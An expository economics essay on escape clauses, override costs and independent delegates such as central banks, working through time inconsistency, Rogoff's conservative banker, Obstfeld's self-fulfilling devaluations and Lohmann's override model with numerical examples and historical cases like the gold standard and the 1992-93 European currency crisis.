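# Escape clauses and the cost of overruling an independent delegate

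## Why a principal ties its own hands, and what it loses

An escape clause is a provision that allows someone to set a commitment aside in exceptional circumstances, usually at a cost. Such clauses are important when a principal hands a decision to an independent delegate but keeps the right to take it back. The standard case is a government that lets a central bank set interest rates. If the government overrides the bank by substituting its own decision, the override cost is whatever the government loses apart from the effects of the new decision itself. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, give the example of the British Treasury, which may instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". The bank would have no real independence if overriding it cost nothing, but the government would have no way out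 of a disaster if the cost were unlimited. Most of the theory about costs in between comes from monetary economics, but the same trade-off arises with any delegate who takes a longer view than the principal, and an AI system could be such a delegate.

A principal with discretion can decide afresh each time, so it can do anything that a principal bound by a rule can do, and more. This makes it puzzling that a principal would ever give the decision away. According to Stanley Fischer's survey *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, discretion seemed to dominate rules for this reason until 1977, when the idea of time inconsistency changed that view. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when made but its maker no longer wants to follow it when the time comes. Time inconsistency has two forms, with different causes and cures.

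### A temptation that other people's expectations create

Suppose a society is better off if nobody builds on a certain flood plain, but levees are worth their cost once houses stand there. If the government could bind itself never to build levees, nobody would move in and no levees would be needed. But people foresee that the government will protect any houses that are built, so they build them, and the army's engineers then build the levees. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) used this example to introduce a general result about economic planning.

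Taxes on savings create the same problem, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) illustrates with a simple case. Before people save, the government wants to limit the tax on capital, because a heavy tax discourages saving. Once they have saved, the tax no longer affects how much capital there is, so the government does best to take all the income from capital before it taxes wages. People who expect this save nothing. The whole tax burden then falls on labour, and everyone is worse off than under the moderate tax that the government could not credibly promise.

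Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that later policymakers will choose in the same way. Choosing policy this way leaves out the effect of tomorrow's policy on what people do today, because by the time the policymaker acts, people have already formed the expectations that policy needed to influence. The consistent policy is therefore optimal only where that effect is absent or makes no difference to welfare. Kydland and Prescott state that the poor result "is not due to myopia", since the policymaker takes the entire future into account. Their case for rules, unlike Milton Friedman's earlier one, does not depend on ignorance about when and how strongly policy works.

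### Present bias

The other form of time inconsistency involves only one person. Someone with present bias multiplies every future payoff, whether it comes tomorrow or in ten years, by the same factor, beta, which is below 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* illustrates this with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Asked on February 1, almost everyone prefers the seven hours. If beta is 0.8, the two jobs count as 5.6 and 6.4 hours on that day, because both are in the future. On April 1 the seven hours are immediate and count in full, while the eight still count as 6.4, so the person puts the work off despite having learned nothing new since February. Any beta below 7/8 produces this reversal.

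*Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, by Laibson, pointed out that such a person has a reason to restrict his or her own later choices. In Laibson's model, the restriction is an asset whose owner has to start a sale one period before receiving the money, so the owner cannot spend it on a sudden urge. (Kydland and Prescott saw a use for delay in government too, in the form of a legal lag between a policy decision and its taking effect.) Without such a device, foresight can help or hurt. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish naive people, who do not foresee their future lapses, from sophisticated people, who do. Sophistication reduces procrastination over unpleasant tasks, but it also makes people take pleasant things too early, because they expect to give in later anyway.

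Everyday arguments for central bank independence tend to mix the two forms. Anna Kovner, director of research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, writes in Econ Focus (2026) that politicians who face re-election favour growth now over results later, which is close to present bias. She adds that the public understands this and comes to expect higher inflation, which is Kydland and Prescott's mechanism. Mixing the two does no harm in a short essay, but the difference matters when choosing a delegate. A principal guarding against present bias wants a delegate who shares its long-run aims but lacks the bias. That delegate would not help against the temptation that expectations create, because someone with exactly the principal's aims would face the same expectations and give in to the same temptation. Resisting it requires a delegate whose aims differ slightly from the principal's.

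### The inflation bias

An invented example makes this exact. Its numbers come from no actual economy, and they serve only to compare arrangements. Let y be output, measured from its normal level, p inflation, pe the inflation that people expect, and z a shock that lowers output when it is positive, such as a jump in the price of oil:

y = p - pe - z

Surprise inflation raises output because firms and workers have already fixed wages in money terms, so that higher prices make labour cheaper. Inflation that everyone expected does nothing for output. The principal's loss is

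(y - k)^2 + p^2, with k = 1

so the principal would like output one unit above normal and inflation at zero. In nine years out of ten z is 0. In the tenth it is +6 or -6, with equal probability. People form their expectations before the shock and the policymaker acts after it, an order that gives flexibility, the ability to respond to a shock that a commitment did not provide for, its value.

Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, justify wanting output above normal by pointing to existing distortions. Income taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be efficient, so society as a whole gains from a little extra employment. The policymaker in their model has the same preferences as the public.

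Under discretion the principal observes z, takes pe as given and minimises the loss, which gives

p = (pe + z + 1)/2

People can do this calculation too. Since z averages zero, they expect inflation of (pe + 1)/2, which matches their expectation pe only when pe = 1. Inflation therefore averages 1, while output averages 0, the same as it would with no inflation. That extra unit of inflation is the inflation bias. In the Academy's version of the model, the bias grows with the weight that policymakers put on unemployment, so policymakers who care most about jobs get more inflation without creating more jobs. The expected loss under discretion is 3.80.

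A principal that simply promises zero inflation has a reason to break the promise once people believe it. In an ordinary year, with z = 0, keeping the promise leaves the principal with a loss of 1, the penalty for output short of its target. Breaking it with inflation of one half raises output by one half and reduces the loss to 0.5. If people foresee this and expect the discretionary rate, the loss is 2. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, likewise rank successful cheating first, keeping the rule second and discretion last. They also asked whether fear of losing the public's trust could enforce the rule without any law. In their model, a government that cheats faces one period in which people expect the discretionary rate. Because this punishment comes a period later and the government discounts it, it never quite outweighs the gain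 from breaking a promise of zero inflation. The government can credibly promise somewhat higher inflation, but the less patient it is, the closer the outcome is to discretion.

Suppose instead that the principal could commit in advance to a response to every possible shock. It would then choose zero average inflation, since higher average inflation cannot raise average output. It would split each shock evenly between inflation and output by setting p = z/2. After a shock of +6, inflation rises to 3 and output falls by 3. The expected loss is 2.80, the lowest any arrangement can achieve here without fooling people. Of this, 1.00 comes from the unreachable output target and 1.80 is unavoidable damage from shocks.

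Real rules cannot list every shock, so the practical alternative is a simple rule, such as zero inflation always. This removes the bias but produces a loss of 4.60, more than under discretion, because the +6 shock now falls on output in full. The fixed rule would beat discretion only if the variance of z were below 2, and here it is 3.6. Halving the probability of the extreme shocks narrowly reverses the ranking, with a loss of 2.80 under the rule and 2.90 under discretion. *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (Rogoff 2021) gives a historical example of what a fixed rule can miss. Friedman wanted to write constant growth of the money supply into the American constitution. He did not foresee the changes in payment systems that later made the demand for money very unstable, and a constitutional rule would have locked in the mistake.

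### Rogoff's conservative delegate

The arrangement that most countries eventually chose lies between these two. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that society appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation than society itself does. In the example this conservative delegate minimises

(y - k)^2 + (1 + b)p^2

where b measures the extra weight on inflation. The same steps as before give expected inflation of 1/(1 + b) and actual inflation of

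p = 1/(1 + b) + z/(2 + b)

A larger b shrinks both terms. The first is the bias, which the principal appointed the delegate to reduce. The delegate dislikes inflation more than the principal does, so it is less tempted to surprise people with inflation, and people know this and expect less of it. The second term is the response to the shock, which the principal would have liked to keep at z/2. With b = 1, the delegate lets inflation rise by only 2 after a shock of +6, and output falls by 4, where the ideal response would have limited the fall to 3. The delegate cannot reduce the bias without also weakening the response to the shock, because the same dislike of inflation determines both.

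| Arrangement | Average inflation | Output when z = +6 | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal state-contingent commitment | 0 | -3 | 0 | 1.80 | 2.80 |
| Conservative delegate, b = 1 | 0.50 | -4 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 3.25 |
| Conservative delegate, b = 2 | 0.33 | -4.5 | 0.11 | 2.25 | 3.36 |
| Discretion | 1 | -3 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 3.80 |
| Fixed zero-inflation rule | 0 | -6 | 0 | 3.60 | 4.60 |

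(The expected loss in each row includes the 1.00 that the output target costs under every arrangement.)

Rogoff proved that the ideal delegate in this model is always more conservative than the principal, with a large but finite weight on inflation. At b = 0, the delegate is a copy of the principal and responds to shocks exactly as the principal would wish. A small increase in b barely worsens that response but immediately reduces the inflation bias. Moving b from 0 to 0.1 cuts the loss from average inflation by about 0.17 and raises the loss from shocks by about 0.004. The trade-off worsens steadily as b rises. The best b is about 0.96, where the loss is 3.25, the same to two decimals as at b = 1, and b = 2 is too high. As b grows without limit, the delegate's policy approaches the fixed zero-inflation rule, which has a loss of 4.60.

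The principal gives up flexibility to gain credibility, the degree to which others expect it to keep a commitment. Looking back, Rogoff thinks any realistic model contains this trade-off. Later economists proposed incentive contracts for central bankers as a way to avoid it.

In 1985 only a handful of countries had a central bank with meaningful independence, but it has since become the international norm. Kovner cites research from the 1990s that links independence to lower inflation without worse output or employment, and the link also holds within the OECD group of mostly rich countries. Rogoff attributes some of the worldwide fall in inflation to cheap Chinese imports and computers, but judges from the timing in different countries that independence contributed the most. This is decent support for the first half of the model, but not proof, since a public that hates inflation may both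 create an independent bank and punish governments that inflate. The findings are less informative about the second half. The Academy describes them as showing no increase in average unemployment, but the model doesn't predict one. It predicts that the drawback of a conservative delegate is larger swings around the average.

A more basic doubt concerns k. If the principal were content with normal output, so that k = 0, discretion would produce the ideal response to every shock, with the same loss of 1.80, and nobody would need a delegate. Lengwiler and Orphanides (1999) dropped the assumed conflict between stable prices and full employment, allowed inflation to adjust slowly, and found that a rule remained optimal only in certain circumstances. Some central bankers may also see that surprise inflation is futile and refrain from it, a point Mihov and Sibert take from the economist Bennett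 McCallum.

Recent work points the other way. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues (2024) put a central bank that cannot commit into a standard modern model of the economy and found a large welfare loss compared with inflation targeting. In their model, long-run inflation rises when labour-market distortions permanently worsen, which is roughly what a higher k means. They also discuss a less common view, that globalisation, demographics and fiscal restraint once eased the pressure on central banks to inflate and may now be going into reverse. The old bias could then return as occasional bursts of high inflation. On this evidence, k is probably above zero, but it may change from one decade to the next.

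Rogoff's referees had a different complaint, that the government could take away a central bank's independence whenever convenient. He replied that independence creates frictions and barriers to interference, and that these might be enough. The government's power to interfere could also be useful, though neither side treated it that way. The best conservative delegate, at 3.25, is 0.45 worse than the ideal commitment, at 2.80. Of that gap, 0.25 comes from the inflation that people still expect and 0.20 from the delegate's weak response to shocks, and no value of b reduces both. But a strict delegate does harm only in the one year in ten when z is not zero. A delegate who stayed strict in ordinary years and gave way in extreme ones would therefore do better than any delegate with a fixed b. An escape clause or a costly override, the device that Susanne Lohmann added to Rogoff's model in 1992,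 is an attempt to get that behaviour, and in this example it could gain at most 0.45.

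## Escape clauses attached to a fixed rule

The fixed zero-inflation rule and discretion are the two worst arrangements in the example, with losses of 4.60 and 3.80. A mixture of them does better than either, and better than any conservative delegate. The principal follows the rule in ordinary years, drops it when a shock is large enough, and incurs a fixed cost C each time it does so. There is no delegate yet, since the principal both makes and breaks the commitment.

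Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, proposed this mixture as much because policymakers' knowledge is limited as because they are tempted to inflate. A central bank can write down how it will respond to events that recur, but wars, jumps in commodity prices and financial panics are too rare for that. After the stock market crash of October 1987, for example, people broadly agreed on the right response, but nobody could say with much confidence how much of the emergency money to leave in the system once prices had settled. A rule detailed enough to cover such events would need constant revision, and the public could not tell an honest revision from an inflationary surprise. Flood and Isard therefore wanted a rule simple enough for anyone to check, which the bank would override only in "abnormal circumstances". They contrasted this with announcing a rule and not taking it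 seriously, which they thought some authorities had done.

The option to override also weakens some standard objections to simple rules. A central bank that targets the money value of national output responds badly to a poor harvest or an oil shock, because it tightens policy when prices rise or creates inflation when output falls. This matters much less if the bank can drop the target in those years.

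### When the principal leaves the rule

Suppose people expect inflation of pe and a shock z arrives. If the principal keeps inflation at zero, output is -pe - z and the loss is

(pe + k + z)^2

If it drops the rule, it chooses the same inflation as under discretion, (pe + k + z)/2. This closes half of the gap between output and its target at the price of an equal amount of inflation, and the loss falls by half. The gain from dropping the rule is therefore

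(pe + k + z)^2 / 2

and the principal drops it when this exceeds C.

Suppose C, the cost of dropping the rule, is 1, and people expect the principal to drop it only after a shock of +6 or -6. Inflation is then (pe + 7)/2 after a shock of +6, (pe - 5)/2 after a shock of -6, and zero in the other nine years out of ten. Average inflation is 0.05(pe + 1), which equals pe only when pe is about 0.05. The gain from dropping the rule is then 0.55 in an ordinary year, 24.9 after a shock of +6 and 12.2 after a shock of -6. Because the gain exceeds C only after the extreme shocks, the principal drops the rule only then, as people expected. The expected loss is 2.85, compared with 2.80 for the ideal commitment and 3.25 for the best conservative delegate.

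Even in years when the principal drops the rule, inflation averages only 0.53, compared with 1 under discretion. People set their wages expecting that the rule will probably hold, so the principal has less expected inflation to match. Flood and Isard derive the same effect for any positive probability of following the rule.

The figure of 2.85 leaves out C. The principal incurs C one year in ten, so the loss is 2.95 if society as a whole bears it. Flood and Isard assumed that society does not bear C, and had in mind a penalty on the central bankers, such as smaller bonuses or "endless Congressional testimony". They also wanted central bankers whose preferences resemble the public's, since the penalty would provide the discipline that Rogoff expected from the banker's dislike of inflation.

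The mixture is not always best. In Flood and Isard's worked case, shocks are spread evenly between a lower and an upper limit, and society cares equally about output and prices, as in the example here. The mixture beats both rigid adherence and discretion as long as the largest possible shock exceeds k. If the largest possible shock is smaller than k, flexibility brings too little benefit and the plain rule is better.

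### Lohmann's correction

Flood and Isard assumed that the central bank would override the rule after any shock beyond a certain size, whether good or bad. Lohmann (1990) corrected this in a comment also titled *Monetary Policy Strategies*. According to *Inflation rules with consistent escape clauses* (Alexius, 1999), the correction is that equal limits for good and bad shocks are inconsistent with the rest of the model whenever the employment target differs from the natural rate.

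The principal tolerates larger favourable shocks than adverse ones because it wants output k above normal even without a shock. An adverse shock widens the gap between actual and desired output, while a favourable shock must close that gap before it can push output above the target. With C = 8 and pe at 0.05, the principal would drop the rule after any adverse shock above 2.9, but only after favourable shocks above 5.1.

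In the example, this makes no difference for moderate values of C, because both extreme shocks lie beyond the limits. At C = 15, however, the principal drops the rule after a shock of +6 but keeps it after a shock of -6, so bursts of deflation no longer offset bursts of inflation. Expected inflation rises to 0.18 and the loss to 3.70, even before counting C. Alexius solved the corrected model for evenly spread shocks and found highly asymmetric limits in numerical examples. The correction does not undermine the case for an escape clause, but a single fixed cost produces a clause that mostly permits inflation. A principal that wants a more balanced clause has to attach a higher cost to inflationary departures than to deflationary ones.

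### The gold standard

Governments used escape clauses long before economists modelled them. Under the gold standard, a country promised to exchange its money for gold at a fixed price. Bordo and Kydland (1990) argue in *The gold standard as a rule* that before 1914 England, and to a lesser extent the United States, treated this promise as a contingent rule, which the government could suspend during a war on the understanding that it would restore the original price afterwards. Britain suspended payments in gold in 1797, during its wars with France, and resumed them in 1821. The United States suspended them during the Civil War and resumed in 1879. According to Bordo's *Gold Standard*, the American price stayed at $20.67 an ounce from 1834 to 1933, so the United States resumed at its prewar price.

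Several things made the return to gold believable. Everyone could see whether there was a war, and no government would start one merely to print money. People had little reason to expect a suspension in peacetime, because the government could not have passed it off as a use of the clause. The government had also fixed in advance the price at which it would return to gold, so no one could dispute later whether it had kept its word. The promise was useful during the war too, because people hold paper money more willingly if they expect to exchange it for gold at full value one day. A government that had returned to gold once could use that record to borrow in the next war.

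Restoring the old price also meant undoing much of the wartime rise in prices. Under Flood and Isard's clause, the central bank only has to return to zero inflation after an emergency, and prices stay at their new level. The older version did more to protect long-run expectations, but it required a painful fall in prices after the war.

*The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable* reports 38 suspensions, of which 24 ended in a return to gold without devaluation and 14 did not. That is a good record compared with the twentieth-century paper-money experiments that ended in hyperinflation. Bordo and Kydland add that many countries outside the core seem to have regarded the rule more as a desirable goal. The clause worked best for governments that people already trusted, so the gold standard is weak evidence that an escape clause can create trust.

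A government also doesn't have to return to the rule as soon as the emergency ends. Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, model a government that has no rule and decides each year whether to adopt one for good. With the numbers they chose, a permanent rule beats permanent discretion whatever the current shock, but the government still puts off committing in about 30 percent of cases because waiting a year keeps its options open. The chance of it waiting five years is only about 1 in 400 with these numbers. But the same reasoning makes a government slow to leave a rule it already has, so whether it follows the rule at a given time depends partly on whether it was following it before.

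### Obstfeld's objection

The discussion so far has assumed that people expect the principal to keep the rule in ordinary years. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, asked what happens if they don't. In his model, a government fixes its exchange rate and can devalue at a political cost. Workers and firms agree on wages one period ahead. If they expect a devaluation, they agree on higher wages to make up for the higher prices it will bring. If the government then holds the exchange rate, those wages are too high and unemployment rises. Higher unemployment makes devaluation more attractive, so expecting a devaluation can cause one.

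The same thing happens in the example at C = 1. If people expect the principal to drop the rule every year, they expect inflation of 1, as under discretion. In an ordinary year, zero inflation would then push output one unit below normal and two units below the target, for a loss of 4. Dropping the rule cuts the loss to 2. This gain of 2 exceeds the cost of 1, so the principal drops the rule. It also does so after the extreme shocks, where the gains are 32 and 8. People's expectations are again correct, but the expected loss is now 3.80, or 4.80 including the cost that the principal incurs every year. That is worse than having no escape clause. Only the expectations differ from the previous case.

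Both outcomes are possible when C is between about 0.55 and 2. These limits are the principal's gains from breaking the rule in an ordinary year under different expectations. When people trust the rule and pe is 0.05, the gain is 0.55. At any lower cost the principal breaks the rule in ordinary years even if people trust it, so the good outcome is impossible. When people expect the principal to drop the rule every year, the gain is 2. At any higher cost the principal would keep the rule in ordinary years, contrary to what people expect.

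| Cost C | When the principal drops the rule | Expected inflation | Expected loss | Loss including the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Every year | 1 | 3.80 | 4.30 |
| 1 (first equilibrium) | After +6 or -6 | 0.05 | 2.85 | 2.95 |
| 1 (second equilibrium) | Every year | 1 | 3.80 | 4.80 |
| 3 | After +6 or -6 | 0.05 | 2.85 | 3.15 |
| 15 | After +6 only | 0.18 | 3.70 | 4.45 |
| 30 | Never | 0 | 4.60 | 4.60 |

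At C = 1, the principal gains from dropping the rule in ordinary years if expected inflation is above 0.41. If people start out expecting 0.5, the principal drops the rule every year and inflation averages 0.75. If they then expect 0.75, average inflation rises further, and repeated revisions take it toward 1. If people start out expecting 0.3, the principal keeps the rule in ordinary years and expectations fall back toward 0.05. A moderate rise in expected inflation is therefore enough to move the economy from the low-inflation outcome to the high-inflation one.

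In the example, setting C a little above 2 eliminates the bad outcome. The loss is then 3.05 even with the cost included, still better than under the best conservative delegate. But the safe level depends on k. The bad outcome remains possible up to a cost of 2k^2, so if k rose from 1 to 1.5, the limit would rise from 2 to 4.5, and a cost of 3 that had been high enough would allow both outcomes again. The example also favors a high cost because it has no shocks between an ordinary year and a disaster. When shocks come in all sizes, a higher cost rules out some departures that would have been worthwhile.

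Obstfeld's shocks do come in all sizes. In each of four cases, he set the cost of devaluing at the level that produces the best possible escape clause, provided people expect that clause. He measured losses as the percentage by which the shocks would have to grow to do the same damage under an ideal commitment. The first column below gives the share of any employment gap, including the part caused by expected devaluation, that the government tries to offset. That share is one half in the example used here.

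| Share offset | Distortion k | Loss with a rigid exchange rate | Loss in the intended equilibrium | Loss in other equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0075 | 41 | 26 | None exist |
| 0.90 | 0.0075 | 216 | 137 | 150 |
| 0.90 | 0.015 | 216 | 190 | 265 |
| 0.75 | 0.015 | 100 | 87 | 240 and 329 |

The escape clause works as intended in the first case. In the second it can go wrong, but even then it does better than a rigid exchange rate. In the last two cases, where the government's temptation is twice as strong, the intended outcome is only slightly better than a rigid rate and the other possible outcomes are far worse. In the worst of them, people expect the currency to lose 4.4 percent per period, almost the 4.5 percent they would expect if the government had made no commitment. In the fourth case, a 6 percent chance of the milder of the two bad outcomes is enough to make the rigid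 rate the better choice.

It is harder to say which case describes a real government. Obstfeld imagined a policymaker so opposed to inflation that they would accept three years of 2 percent extra unemployment to lower it permanently by one percentage point. If this policymaker faces no temptation to inflate, that willingness implies an offset share of about 0.74, close to the worrying fourth case, but if k is 0.01, it implies only 0.50, as in the harmless first case. So the calculation does not show that escape clauses are usually dangerous, although Obstfeld was right that a government could look tough and still be at risk.

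He also considered penalties that grow with the size of a devaluation. They would help only if whoever designed them knew the structure of the economy in great detail. Also, a penalty that falls on everyone cannot by itself get the policymaker to follow the best clause. The penalty has to hurt the policymaker without hurting society, for example through a salary cut, with the money returned to the government's budget.

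The objection depends on the assumption, made in both Obstfeld's model and the example, that an extra unit of output is worth more when output is already low and unemployment high. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, also give the government a fixed cost of breaking its promise. In their model a bad shock, such as a balance-of-payments crisis, can make each unit of surprise devaluation more valuable, but its value does not depend on how much devaluation people expected. Expected devaluation then hurts the government equally whether or not it devalues, so it does not affect the decision. The government devalues when the shock is large relative to the cost, and Obstfeld's second equilibrium cannot arise. Obstfeld's assumption seems more realistic for an elected government, since pressure to act surely grows as unemployment rises, whether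 a shock or high wages caused it.

Cukierman and colleagues also explain why governments don't make breaking a promise so costly that nobody doubts they will keep it. A large enough shock may force a government to break the promise anyway, and it then has to bear the cost. Cukierman and colleagues conclude that policymakers will make strong commitments only when they have a good chance of keeping them, by which time they may no longer need such commitments.

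### The European crisis of 1992-93

Obstfeld wrote about the European Monetary System, whose exchange-rate mechanism kept currencies within narrow bands around agreed rates. A member could change its rate only with the others' agreement, which made devaluation more costly than for a country acting alone. He thought Italy already showed the symptoms of a promise that people only half believed. In 1989 its unemployment rate was 12.0 percent, against a European Community average of 9.6. Its labour costs per unit of output rose by 6.3 percent, against 2.6, and its short-term interest rates were more than five points above Germany's. He named Italy's large public debt as another possible cause.

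The crisis came twenty months after his paper. In September 1992 speculators sold the pound and the lira so heavily that Britain and Italy left the mechanism, and Spain devalued. More devaluations followed over the next year. In August 1993, after heavy selling of the French franc, the members widened most of the bands to 15 percent on either side.

Economic fundamentals explain much of this without self-fulfilling expectations. German reunification in 1990 led to heavy public spending and rising prices, and the German central bank responded with high interest rates. Countries that had tied their currencies to the mark had to keep their own rates high even as their economies weakened. Italy's costs had also been rising faster than its partners' for years. On this view, speculators merely noticed that some exchange rates could not last. In the terms of the example, Britain and Italy met a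 large shock and used the escape clause for its proper purpose. Britain's later experience supports this reading. The government cut interest rates and, within weeks, adopted an inflation target. Inflation then stayed low, which would be surprising if the country had fallen back into pure discretion.

The attacks of 1993 are harder to explain this way. French inflation was by then below Germany's, and there was little sign that the franc was overvalued. Belgium had changed its rate only twice since 1983, both times slightly, and had announced a firmer link to the mark in June 1990. Monetary Frameworks (2022) records a temporary widening of Belgium's margin against the mark in mid-1993, followed by a return to narrow margins. The French franc also returned to near its old rate within months. A badly overvalued currency would probably not have recovered so quickly. A defender of the fundamentals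 view can reply that French unemployment was high and still rising, so speculators had reason to doubt that the government would tolerate high interest rates for much longer.

That reply concedes part of Obstfeld's argument, because unemployment matters in his account too. *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (Obstfeld 1995) describes a model in which high unemployment may cause a partly self-fulfilling crisis. Similarly, in the example, the size of k and the cost of leaving determine whether both outcomes are possible, and expectations matter only when they are. The two explanations are therefore difficult to separate with data, since both predict attacks on countries with high unemployment. Obstfeld judged in 1995 that recent statistical evidence seemed to support the practical importance of self-reinforcing mechanisms.

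The general idea fits the events better than his original model, which relies on wages. Wages change over months or years, but the pound left the mechanism after a few days of intense selling. The pressure came through currency reserves and interest rates. A government facing speculators has to raise rates to defend its currency, and each increase makes the defence more painful at home. Expecting abandonment therefore still makes it more attractive, but much faster than it would through wages. Fundamentals probably explain most of what happened to Italy and Britain, while expectations probably played a larger part in France and Belgium.

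The wider bands of 1993 gave speculators less reason to attack, since a currency could fall a long way without any government breaking its commitment. In 1999 eleven countries, including France, Belgium and Italy, went to the other extreme and adopted a single currency, with no option to devalue. Giving up that option is the better choice in Obstfeld's last two cases when the risk of a bad equilibrium is substantial.

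## Overruling a delegate: Lohmann's model

Under an escape clause, the same policymaker makes the commitment and breaks it. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann 1989, published in the American Economic Review in 1992) divides these roles between two people. In the model, a government appoints a conservative central banker of the kind Rogoff proposed but can overrule the banker at a fixed cost. The banker knows this and gives way after extreme shocks, so the government never has to do so. In the example, this arrangement reduces the expected loss from 3.25, the best a conservative delegate can do alone, to 2.99, or to 2.90 with a stricter delegate.

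### The order of moves

1. The principal chooses b, the delegate's extra weight on inflation, and c, the cost of an override.
2. People form their expectation of inflation, pe, knowing both b and c.
3. The shock z arrives, and both the principal and the delegate see it.
4. The delegate chooses a rate of inflation.
5. The principal accepts this rate, or overrides it, sets inflation itself and loses c.

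The principal makes the first move before any temptation arises, while it still wants low inflation. After that, only c restrains it.

It is easiest to solve the model backwards, starting with the last move. Let

A = pe + k + z

be the inflation that would bring output all the way to the principal's target. The principal's loss is (p - A)^2 + p^2, which is smallest at p = A/2. Any other rate adds twice the squared distance from A/2, so an override gains the principal

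2(p - A/2)^2

and the principal overrides when this exceeds c. In other words, it accepts any inflation rate within sqrt(c/2) of the one it wants.

The delegate's own choice, ignoring the principal, is A/(2 + b). This is too close to zero for the principal, which would gain

A^2 b^2 / (2(2 + b)^2)

by overriding. With b = 2, the gain is A^2/8. If that is less than c, the delegate can safely do what it likes. If it is more than c, the delegate can hold out, in which case the principal sets inflation at A/2, or it can move toward A/2 just far enough to make an override pointless. Moving is better for the delegate, since inflation then ends up closer to its own choice. When A is positive, it sets

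p = A/2 - sqrt(c/2)

and when A is negative, it adds sqrt(c/2) instead. This is accommodation.

The government is now indifferent between accepting the bank's decision and overriding it. Geraats (2005), in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique*, points out that such a model must assume an indifferent government leaves the bank alone. Otherwise the bank would want to concede slightly more than this amount, and because there is no smallest extra concession, the model would have no equilibrium.

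The principal never overrides, but when the delegate accommodates, the principal's loss is still c higher than under the policy it wanted, the same as if it had overridden. The delegate concedes only enough to prevent an override, so it keeps the whole benefit of avoiding one. This weakens Flood and Isard's idea that the cost could fall on policymakers alone. Even if c were only a politician's embarrassment, the delegate would exploit it, and everyone would be left with a worse policy.

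### Small shocks and large ones

For small values of A, the delegate with b = 2 raises inflation by a quarter of a unit for each extra unit of shock. Once it begins to accommodate, it raises inflation by half a unit, as the principal would. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, describe this as a rule under which the bank responds proportionately more to large disturbances than to small ones.

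With c = 2, for example, inflation is 0.34 in an ordinary year. A shock of +2 raises it by 0.50, a quarter of the shock, and a shock of +6 raises it by 2.34, or 39 percent of the shock. The delegate begins to accommodate adverse shocks at about 2.6 but favourable ones only at about 5.4. Lohmann pointed out the same asymmetry in her correction to Flood and Isard.

A central bank could behave this way without responding to the threat of an override. Rozsypal (2013), in *The Optimal Monetary Policy Rule*, obtains a nonlinear response in a model with no politician. His central bank announces a policy, and the public sees only a noisy signal of what the bank then does. The noise lets the bank deviate from its announcement when deviating is most valuable, and the bank is stricter at other times so that the deviations average out. Data on inflation and output therefore could not confirm Lohmann's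 mechanism without evidence that the bank was watching the government.

### The best override cost

Suppose that b = 2 and that the delegate accommodates only after shocks of +6 and -6. The two concessions, of sqrt(c/2) each, have opposite signs and cancel out on average, so average inflation is 0.275(pe + 1). This equals expected inflation, pe, when pe is about 0.38. In an ordinary year A is therefore 1.38, and the principal would gain 0.238 by overriding the delegate. The delegate leaves policy at its own choice in ordinary years only if c is higher than this gain, called the ordinary temptation.

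| Override cost c | When the delegate accommodates | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation after +6 | Average inflation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every year | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.80 |
| 0.1 | Every year | 0.58 | 3.58 | 0.60 | 3.18 |
| 0.24 | After +6 or -6 | 0.34 | 3.34 | 0.38 | 2.99 |
| 2 | After +6 or -6 | 0.34 | 2.69 | 0.38 | 3.17 |
| 4 | After +6 only | 0.34 | 2.27 | 0.36 | 3.27 |
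| 7 | Never | 0.33 | 1.83 | 0.33 | 3.36 |

At c = 0 the principal gets the policy it wants every year, and the outcome is the same as under discretion. When c is about 7 or higher, the delegate can ignore the principal, so the outcome is that of Rogoff's conservative banker with b = 2. The best value of c is just above the principal's temptation to overrule in an ordinary year. Raising c further changes nothing in ordinary years and only lets the delegate concede less after extreme shocks. Lowering c below the temptation makes the delegate accommodate in ordinary years too, and people then expect more inflation.

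Setting c too low is worse than setting it too high. An error of 0.1 on the low side raises the expected loss by more than 0.11, while the same error on the high side raises it by 0.01, because the extra cost matters in only one year out of ten.

At c = 0.24 the override reduces credibility, since average inflation is 0.38 and the same delegate without an override would keep it to 0.33. The override adds 0.03 to the loss from average inflation but lowers the loss from shocks from 2.25 to 1.85. Rozsypal objects that Lohmann's solution neither removes the inflation bias completely nor gives the best balance between inflation and output. Both points are correct, and together they account for the remaining gap of 0.19 between this arrangement and the ideal commitment.

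A stricter delegate can close about half of that gap. Without an override, the best b is about 0.96, because strictness does great harm after extreme shocks. The override removes most of that harm, so the principal can appoint a delegate who keeps inflation lower in ordinary years. If the principal sets the best c for each delegate, the expected loss is 3.11 at b = 1, 2.92 at b = 5 and 2.90 at b = 18, where the best c is about 0.49. Without the override, a delegate with b = 18 would produce a loss of 4.26, which is worse than discretion.

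Values of b above 18 bring no further improvement. The example exaggerates how strict the delegate should be, because every year in it is either perfectly calm or a disaster. If moderate shocks were common, a very strict delegate would respond too little to them, and the principal would tolerate this because overruling the delegate would not be worth the cost for any single shock.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

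Obstfeld showed that an escape clause attached to a fixed rule can fail because people expect it to. In the example with a cost of 1, inflation under the rule stays at zero until A reaches 1.41 and then jumps to 0.71. If a small rise in expected inflation pushes A past this point, actual inflation rises by much more than expected inflation did, so the higher expectation can prove correct.

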